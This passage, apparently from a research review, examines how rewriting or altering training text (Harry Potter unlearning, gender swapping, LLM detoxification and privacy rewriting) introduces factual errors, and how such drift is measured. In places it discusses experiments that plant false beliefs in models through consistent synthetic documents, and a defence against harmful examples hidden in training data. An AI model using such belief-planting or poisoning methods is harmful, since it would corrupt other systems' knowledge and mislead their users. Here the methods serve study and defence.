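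This second explanation fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose documents all supported the same description. A collection of individually altered documents, by contrast, may contain thousands of errors but only a few that agree with one another. The test is limited, though, because it counts correct answers and does not measure whether a model has adopted particular falsehoods from the text.

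### Replacing the distinctive terms of Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes the closest precedent for targeted word replacement, a method for making Llama-2-7b behave as if it had never trained on the Harry Potter books. The method used 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of synthetic text about them.

To make a model forget the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich used several steps to produce a plausible alternative for each word, one that a model unfamiliar with the books might have predicted. If they had simply penalised the model for correctly predicting the next word, the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry" would also have taught it to forget what normally follows "my name is".

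1. GPT-4 read passages from the text, listed names and expressions peculiar to the books, and suggested a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry".
2. A program replaced the listed terms, and the original Llama model predicted each next word of the altered text. After "Harry Potter studies", the model favours "magic". After the same phrase with an ordinary name, it may prefer "art".
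3. The researchers trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favoured words from them even more strongly. They used this copy to find and suppress any such words that remained among the predictions.
4. They fine-tuned the original model to predict the resulting generic words after the original, unaltered text.

The third step works on the score that a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. If v is a word's score from the original model on the altered text, and v⁺ is its score from the further-trained copy on the original text, then

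new score = v − 5 · max(0, v⁺ − v)

Suppose "magic" scores 4 in the original model and 5 in the copy. Its new score is 4 − 5 × 1 = −1. If "art" scores 3 in both, it keeps its score and now ranks above "magic". The word with the highest new score becomes the training target.

The fourth step distinguishes this method from ordinary word-list substitution. Just training a model on the altered books would mostly teach it about another series, in which Jon plays Skyball, and leave its knowledge of Harry's adventures intact. Eldan and Russinovich similarly note that swapping the model's internal representations of "Harry" and "Jon" would only rename the character. To make the model forget, they had to break the link between "Harry" and "magic", so they kept "Harry" and changed the prediction that followed it.

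#### When Harry says his name is Jon

Eldan and Russinovich found that training on this mixture of original text and altered predictions made the model write inconsistent text. For example, the original text might contain the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'". The altered text calls Harry "Jon" throughout, so the predicted word after "my name is" would be "Jon". The model would then learn to complete a sentence about Harry with "my name is Jon", the same kind of incoherent association as the mismatched names and pronouns in gender-swapped text.

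They made two changes to prevent this. When a listed term occurred more than once in a block of 512 tokens, they trained only on its first occurrence. They also lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared, so that "Jon" became a less likely target in a passage that had mentioned Harry. A program that replaces words sentence by sentence has neither safeguard.

After 120 training steps, the model's score for familiarity with the books, based on its answers to 300 prompts, had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007. The researchers also tried term replacement without the third step. They could lower familiarity just as far, but this harmed the model's other abilities more.

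| Test | Original model | Full method | Term replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 74.4% | 72.4% | 70% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 44.0% | 41.4% | 40% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.7% | 55.7% | 54% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 66.3% | 65.7% | 61% |

The largest difference was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. Inconsistent names might well harm that ability, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

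#### What the model still knew

The model seldom answered "I don't know." When asked who Harry Potter is, it described him as a British actor, writer and director, and it named a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends. This happened because the training rewarded plausible continuations and did not encourage expressions of ignorance. Removing a fact this way can therefore produce new false statements, such as the claim that Harry is an actor, which no training document contained.

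The model also retained some knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich found that it still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. It also supplied "Mudblood", an insult from the books, when given a description of the word's meaning. They published the model and invited others to look for more knowledge that remained.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten prompts. Two answers named Harry Potter and two came close. One answer correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magic but named Terry Pratchett as the author of the series. Another identified "he who shall not be named" as Voldemar Grunther, a character in a video game. In a later trial about a real man called Harry Potter, the model correctly attributed the books to J.K. Rowling.

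The model could still connect the books to their author in one context but gave the wrong author in another. This looks more like damage to some of the model's associations than complete removal of the knowledge. The evidence is thin because Shostack ran only a handful of prompts and did not try them on the original Llama, which was small enough to get some answers wrong even without the altered training.

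### How models resolve contradictory text

A rewritten collection of training text often contains both the true and the false version of a statement. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers matched the claim that appeared more often or came from the source that looked more trustworthy. Their own experiments suggest that trustworthiness plays only a minor role. They revised their synthetic documents to quote famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and training instilled the falsehood about equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. An encyclopedia's reputation may therefore do little to make a model favor its true sentences over altered copies.

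Models trained on contradictory answers often seem to prefer the correct one, but *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows that a common way of measuring this preference can mislead. Suppose half of the documents give the correct answer to a question and the other half are divided equally among N wrong answers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. With ten wrong answers, the correct one is ten times as likely as any of the others, even though the model has no preference for truth.

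The paper therefore uses a measure that isn't inflated when the errors are divided. On its main collection, only the model with 86 million parameters showed some real preference for the truth, scoring 59 percent for correctness against random errors. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance.

Errors that followed a learnable rule affected models more than random errors did. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the score fell from 5 points above the level that indicates no preference to 7 points below it. The correct answer was still more likely than the specific wrong answer that the rule selected. The shift probably occurred because a model can learn to predict errors that follow a rule, but not random ones.

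*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes an experiment closer to gender swapping. The paper continues a model's pretraining on pairs of biographies of the same person that differ in only one detail, such as the person's university. It then prompts the model for that detail and examines how the two answers compete inside the model. A gender-swapped biography also keeps most of the original and contradicts it on a few points.

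### Scattered swaps and consistent replacements

No published experiment appears to have compared scattered word swaps with documents that consistently state the same falsehoods, so applying these results to rewritten text requires inference.

Full-copy CDA produces a collection with as many sentences about pregnant men as about pregnant women. The errors always replace "she" with "he", so the false probability is concentrated on one alternative. These errors should therefore mislead a model more than random mistakes would. But the true sentences remain, and no document explains how men become pregnant or describes the consequences. Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs using documents that agreed with one another and included both explanations and consequences. CDA should therefore cause uncertainty more often than false belief, which fits the smaller gaps between male and female words that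 Zakizadeh and colleagues measured.

False statements about individuals could be more persuasive. When CDS uses a fixed list of name pairs, the swapped documents about Marie Curie all credit Carl Curie, so they repeat the same falsehood, as the synthetic documents do.

The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is a poor guide to how many such errors are safe. Slocum and colleagues were changing a finished model that had already learned the truth about many of the statements. A model has no earlier correct information to override if the first document it trains on about an obscure person is an altered one, and Chang and colleagues found that a partly trained model began to learn invented facts from single exposures. But Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents stated their falsehood clearly and supported it at length, whereas a swapped pronoun may affect only a passing remark.

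Word-list substitution resembles the synthetic documents more than CDA does, because the altered dictionary entries for "crippled" would consistently label "disabled" as outdated. Unlike with the synthetic documents, though, nobody has revised the rest of the collection to match. A model may learn from ordinary sentences how to use "disabled" and still give the wrong answer when someone asks whether the word is offensive.

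## Rewriting by language models and how factual drift is measured

Word-list substitution gives a word the same replacement everywhere, whereas a language model can use the context. A model told to remove offensive language may leave "crippled" alone in a dictionary entry and change it in an insult. But it can also change anything else in the passage, including facts unrelated to the offensive words. Developers therefore need to measure factual drift, and some common measures miss obvious errors.

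### The steps of a rewriting pipeline

A pipeline usually starts by detecting the text to rewrite. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with two classifiers and kept the higher score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. As a result, harmless pages get rewritten too. For example, a small Llama model that they tried but did not adopt gave a local rainfall forecast a score of 3, partly because it misidentified the forecast as financial advice. Rewriting such a page has no benefit and could lose the figures in it.

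Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, added a second check to reduce false alarms. Their model compiles a list of words that it associates with toxic text. When it writes one of these words, it checks whether the whole sentence is toxic and rewrites the sentence only if it is.

The next step is the rewriting itself. Often an instruction is all the model gets, but Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, also steered its choice of words. They trained a small model on hate speech and compared its predictions with the rewriter's at every word. For the words that the hate-speech model favoured most strongly relative to the rewriter, they used that model's score t to lower the rewriter's score s:

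new score = s − α|t|

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the disagreement between the two models. If α is 0.5 and a word scores 4 in the rewriter and 6 in the hate-speech model, its new score is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. A model trained on hate speech probably gives high scores to the names of the groups it attacks, so this method could make the rewriter less likely to name the victims in an account of a massacre.

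Many pipelines then check the result. Shao and colleagues generated several rewrites of each text and kept the one with the highest value of

0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

Suppose one rewrite calls a killing a murder and has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95. Another calls it an incident and has a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.84. The first scores 0.825 and the second 0.87, so the pipeline keeps the vaguer version.

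Finally, the developer trains a model on the rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their model to prefer each rewrite to its original, which poses a greater risk to the model's factual knowledge. If a rewrite omits a date, ordinary training doesn't teach the model that date, and preference training also makes the model less likely to produce the original sentence that contained it.

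### Cleaning up posts from 4chan

Jiang and colleagues tested their method, Generative Data Refinement, on 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, each a post and a reply. They prompted Gemini Pro 1.5 to list any true facts in the exchange, write a question and answer about each, and rewrite the messages in neutral language while keeping those facts and as much other detail as possible. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations the same model had made up.

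Jiang and colleagues tested whether the facts had survived by fine-tuning a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and giving it 5,000 of the questions. It answered 92 percent correctly, better than before the training. They concluded that the rewritten text preserved information from the original.

The 92 percent result is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of the questions are easy, such as which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu (Denny's) or whether people consider California's weather good, and a model could answer many of them without having seen the posts. Jiang and colleagues also did not give the quiz to a model trained on the original messages, so the experiment can't show how many facts the rewriting lost. The same prompt produced both the quiz and the rewrites, so if Gemini overlooked a fact, the rewrite could drop it and the quiz would not test for it.

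The quiz would also miss errors that appear in the published examples. In one exchange, a poster accuses someone of wanting "to be swarmed by foreigners". The rewrite is "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration", which attributes the opposite view to that person. Another poster claims that no leftists voted for Brexit. In the rewrite, this becomes a claim that 49 percent of voters in England identify as left-leaning and that none of them voted for Brexit, although many Labour voters did.

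Although the prompt asked Gemini to preserve true facts, its neutral rewrite of the Brexit example preserved a false claim and made it sound like a news report. It is an open question whether a model learns more from the calm version than from the abusive one, though Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent trustworthiness made little difference.

#### Secrets about invented companies

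Jiang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on private information. They generated descriptions of 10,000 invented companies and treated the current chief executive's name as public and the next one's name as secret. They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on the original text, on a rewritten version, and on a version from which a commercial detector had removed people's names.

| Training text | Correct on public facts | Correct on secret facts |
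|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Rewritten by a model | 25% | 0% |
| Names removed by the detector | 0% | 0% |

Rewriting was much better than blanket removal, but the model trained on the rewritten text still answered about a fifth fewer of the public questions than the model trained on the original. Jiang and colleagues call the two results comparable.

The prompt forbade placeholders, so the rewriter made up names. For example, it changed the next head of Anantara Consulting from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. The zero for secret facts does not distinguish a model that had learned nothing about the succession from one that confidently named Rodriguez. This difference hardly matters for privacy, but a model that named Rodriguez would have a false belief.

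#### Harmless numbers

In another test, Jiang and colleagues used more than 20,000 sentences to see whether a model could replace personal identifiers, such as passport numbers, without changing other numbers. Many of the same numbers also appeared in a harmless sentence, for example as the volume of water in a Martian lake. Gemini replaced 99 percent of the identifiers, but its precision on numbers was only 80 percent. If the two kinds of sentence were equally common, that precision implies that it also changed about a quarter of the harmless numbers, which the prompt had told it not to change.

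Smaller models detected about as many identifiers as the large model but changed more harmless numbers. Fine-tuning one of them on 10,000 examples made it more accurate than the large model, so training for the task can remove much of this damage.

### Retelling harmful pages for schoolchildren

Maini and colleagues wanted models to learn about terrible events without learning to endorse them. They used Llama 3.1 8B to turn web pages with safety scores of 1 to 3 into podcasts, textbook chapters, parent-child conversations, and other formats for middle-school students, producing 100 billion tokens. They turned the most harmful pages, which scored 4 or 5, into moral lessons and refusals of harmful requests.

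Maini and colleagues first prompted the model for the main points without explicit details, and the rewrites often left out critical information. Later prompts told the model to keep every idea, explain why it was sensitive and make each sentence safe on its own. The researchers report that the later prompts preserved more facts.

One of their published examples still loses several details. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in which two of the three Black victims are hanging and the third is on the ground. It also mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old postcard of "some people hanging from trees", and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of history. The published part of the conversation leaves out the year, the place and the number of victims. It also wrongly adds the trees,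 which the original doesn't mention. The mob hanged the three men from a light pole. The rewriter probably added trees because they are common in descriptions of other lynchings.

To measure the effect on a trained model, Maini and colleagues trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of training data. The table shows some of the results. The last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on arithmetic.

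| Training text | Average of nine general tests | TriviaQA | MMLU | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten pages | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 20.0% |

TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, comes closest to measuring factual recall, and the MMLU scores are not far above guessing. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the TriviaQA score by 1.6 points but raised the average score by 0.8. Maini and colleagues conclude that their methods do not degrade general abilities, which is fair for the average but does not reflect the drop in TriviaQA.

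Conversations written for children may contain fewer names and dates per page, which could lower the trivia score even if the rewrites taught the model no falsehoods. The fall may also come from chance variation between training runs. Few trivia questions would concern the rewritten pages, so errors like the trees in Duluth would hardly affect the score.

### Rewriting can also raise general scores

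In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used rewriting to defend against harmful examples hidden in training data. To check its effect on ordinary performance, they rewrote LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers, in four ways and fine-tuned four models on each version. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.5 for following instructions when LIMA was rewritten with a general instruction to make the text safe, compared with 59.4 with the original. Its MMLU score was also higher, at 71.1 compared with 67.7. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same instruction and plain paraphrasing each lowered the average over seven tests by about 0.3 points, according to the published scores.

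LIMA is too small to teach a model much of what MMLU covers, so the higher score probably reflects better use of existing knowledge. Such a gain could easily hide a loss of facts from the rewritten examples.

In other studies, MMLU scores both rose and fell. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older models on rewritten hate speech, scores fell by 1.0 to 4.2 points, but the comparison does not separate the effect of rewriting from that of fine-tuning on such a narrow dataset. Zhang and colleagues' method raised the score of a small Llama model from 35.3 to 38.0 percent. We can learn little from these results about the facts in the rewritten passages.

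### Measures of factual drift

Comparing a rewrite with its original avoids the cost of training a model. Consider an invented sentence:

> In 1987 prosecutors charged a guard at Hollin Prison with murdering three inmates.

Here are three possible rewrites:

- Softened charge: "In 1987 prosecutors charged a guard at Hollin Prison with mistreating three inmates."
- Missing number: "In 1987 prosecutors charged a guard at Hollin Prison with murdering inmates."
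- Faithful: "Prosecutors brought charges in 1987 against a Hollin Prison guard for the murder of three inmates."

**Word overlap** counts the words that two texts share. One version doubles the number of shared words and divides it by the total number of words in both texts. The softened sentence shares 12 of its 13 words with the original, so it scores 24/26, or 92 percent. The sentence with the missing number scores 96 percent and the faithful one only 62 percent, so the measure ranks the only accurate rewrite last.

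**Embedding similarity** turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the two lists. It handles synonyms and changes in word order much better. But all three rewrites concern the same guard, prison and criminal case, so they would probably all score high. Changing one word has little effect on the score, even if the new word names a different crime.

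Research on detoxification relies heavily on this measure. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, followed the usual practice of scoring each rewrite for harmlessness, similarity and fluency, and multiplying the three scores. None of them checks facts. Rewrites by people had an average similarity of 77.33, compared with 89.40 for those of an earlier system called YOPO. However, YOPO removed the toxic content from only 82 percent of the sentences, while people removed it from 96 percent. A system can thus get a high similarity score partly by leaving the text alone. (Some of the human rewrites had also changed the meaning, so their lower score is not entirely unfair.)

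One text **entails** another if it implies it, and an entailment check can give different results in each direction. If a guard was charged with murdering three inmates, the guard was also charged with murdering inmates, so checking whether the original implies the rewrite misses the dropped number. Checking whether the rewrite implies the original detects it, because "inmates" does not imply "three inmates". This second check also detects the softened charge, since mistreatment does not imply murder.

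A more detailed version splits each text into separate claims. The original makes five: prosecutors charged a guard, the guard worked at Hollin Prison, the charge came in 1987, it was for murder, and there were three victims. The sentence with the missing number supports four of the five, so its recall is 80 percent. Its precision is 100 percent because the original supports everything it says. Recall falls when a rewrite omits claims, and precision falls when it adds unsupported ones, such as the trees in Duluth.

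**Matching names and numbers** compares "1987", "Hollin Prison" and "three" in the original and the rewrite. It takes little compute and would catch the missing number and the invented name Isabella Rodriguez. But it would miss the softened charge, or a rewrite that swapped the guard and the inmates.

**Question answering** methods write questions from one text and answer them using both the original and the rewrite. The question "How many inmates did the guard allegedly murder?" reveals that the number is missing. The questions have to come from the original, because someone who read only the shortened sentence would have no reason to ask about the number.

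| Measure | Softened charge | Missing number | Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92% | 96% | 62% |
| Embedding similarity | Probably high | Probably high | Probably high |
| Does the original imply the rewrite? | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Does the rewrite imply the original? | No | No | Yes |
| Do names and numbers match? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same answers to questions from the original? | No | No | Yes |
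| Same answers to questions from the rewrite? | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer could check names and numbers in every rewrite, which takes little compute, and check claims in both directions on a sample. This would still miss errors that the rewrite shares with its original, such as the claim about Brexit, because all these measures compare the two texts without checking either against the facts.

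### How reliable the checks are

In practice, a model usually does the checking. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on answers with a known degree of error. They took 100 questions with reference answers from Google's Natural Questions, paraphrased each answer, and then had a model add errors in four steps. In an answer about American Independence Day, for example, the first step changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the last also replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

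They compared two approaches. In the first, a model acts as a judge and scores an answer directly against the reference. In the second, a model splits both texts into claims, and a model then checks each claim for entailment. If a method works, its scores should fall as the number of errors rises. The Pearson correlation between the two is −1 if the scores fall in a straight line, and Kendall's tau is −1 if answers with more errors always score lower.

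| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six models as judges (range) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits claims, a small model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits and checks claims | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The two rows for Llama 3.3 give the fairest comparison because they use the same model, which did better when it only had to split the text into claims. Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.86 means the judge put about 93 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 97 percent for the claim-based method. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer judges may well do better.

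The planted errors mostly replaced one detail with another, while a model that rewrites harmful text may be more likely to omit or soften details. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test changes that preserve the facts. They cite earlier research in which adding empty phrases, such as "the document discusses", raised the scores of some entailment classifiers. This matters for *Safety Pretraining* because its prompts ask for many explanations and warnings.

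Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 rewrites contain a changed fact, and a checker catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the good rewrites. It would flag 180 bad rewrites and 490 good ones. Restoring the original for every flagged text would remove most of the errors, but it would also bring back harmful language in the 490 texts that had been rewritten correctly. People can review small collections instead, but they make mistakes too. Gharsallah and colleagues mention a study that found annotation errors in 35 of 80 difficult examples.

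### Rewriting text more than once

A developer might rewrite the same text several times, first to remove personal data, then to remove insults and finally to improve the style. Much text on the web may also have gone through a language model before a developer collects it. If each rewrite has a 98 percent chance of preserving a given fact, independently of the other rewrites, about 90 percent of the facts remain intact after five rewrites and 82 percent after ten.

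*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied this build-up mainly through translation. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated an English news article into Thai and back. Small changes to the wording, meaning and facts accumulated over the rounds. Adding more languages or models to a chain often made the distortion worse. Translation may cause more errors than rewriting within one language, so the rates may not apply there.

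Real errors are not independent, and not every kind keeps growing. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines changes in how certain a text sounds, such as when "the drug may cause headaches" becomes "the drug causes headaches". Some of these changes compounded in one direction over repeated rounds, but shifts towards less certainty stayed nearly flat, below 15 percent for four of the five models.

Changes in how certain a claim sounds are easy to miss because every name and number stays the same. They matter in text about crime, where dropping "allegedly" turns an accusation into a statement of guilt. Making the models always choose the most likely next word increased the distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 percent, whereas earlier studies found that less randomness reduced other distortions. A setting that protects names and dates might therefore make uncertain claims sound more definite.

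### Designing a matched test

None of these measures can show whether a trained model has learned the errors. To test that, a developer needs to train models that differ only in their training text, so they should start from the same weights and train on the passages in the same order and equally often. Each version of the text needs several training runs, so that the developer can distinguish its effect from chance.

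Besides the original text, the test needs a control in which the same model rewrites the same passages but removes nothing. Any rewriting changes the style, and Halloran and Bhatt's results show that such changes can raise or lower scores by several points. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* used a similar control for deletion by removing an equal number of harmless sentences.

The questions should mainly concern facts near the removed content, such as the year of the Duluth lynchings or the number of victims. A second set should concern facts in passages that the rewriter left alone. Invented results show how to read such a test:

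| Training text | Facts in rewritten passages | Facts in other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| Rewritten, nothing removed | 57% | 60% |
| Rewritten to remove harmful content | 49% | 59% |

In this example, rewording alone cost 3 points and removing harmful content cost another 8.

People, or a model other than the rewriter, should write the questions from the original passages and check the answers against an independent source, because the original may be wrong, as in the post about Brexit. The developer should also record which wrong answers the model gives, to distinguish facts it has lost, such as when the lynchings happened, from falsehoods it has learned, such as that the mob used a tree. Asking each question in several ways, as in the tests of factual gender, helps to show whether an answer reflects a false belief or only the question's wording.

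A model may already know many of the answers from its earlier training. One remedy is to plant invented facts in the passages before rewriting them, as Jiang and colleagues did with facts about companies. Their experiment also used matched training runs, but its main gap was the lack of a control in which nothing was removed. Maini and colleagues trained comparable models from scratch but did not test them on facts from the rewritten pages.

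The test also needs many questions. With 1,000 questions of medium difficulty, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points between two models could be due to the choice of questions alone, though the margin is smaller if the models tend to miss the same ones. Detecting a loss of 1 or 2 points would therefore take several thousand questions about the rewritten passages.
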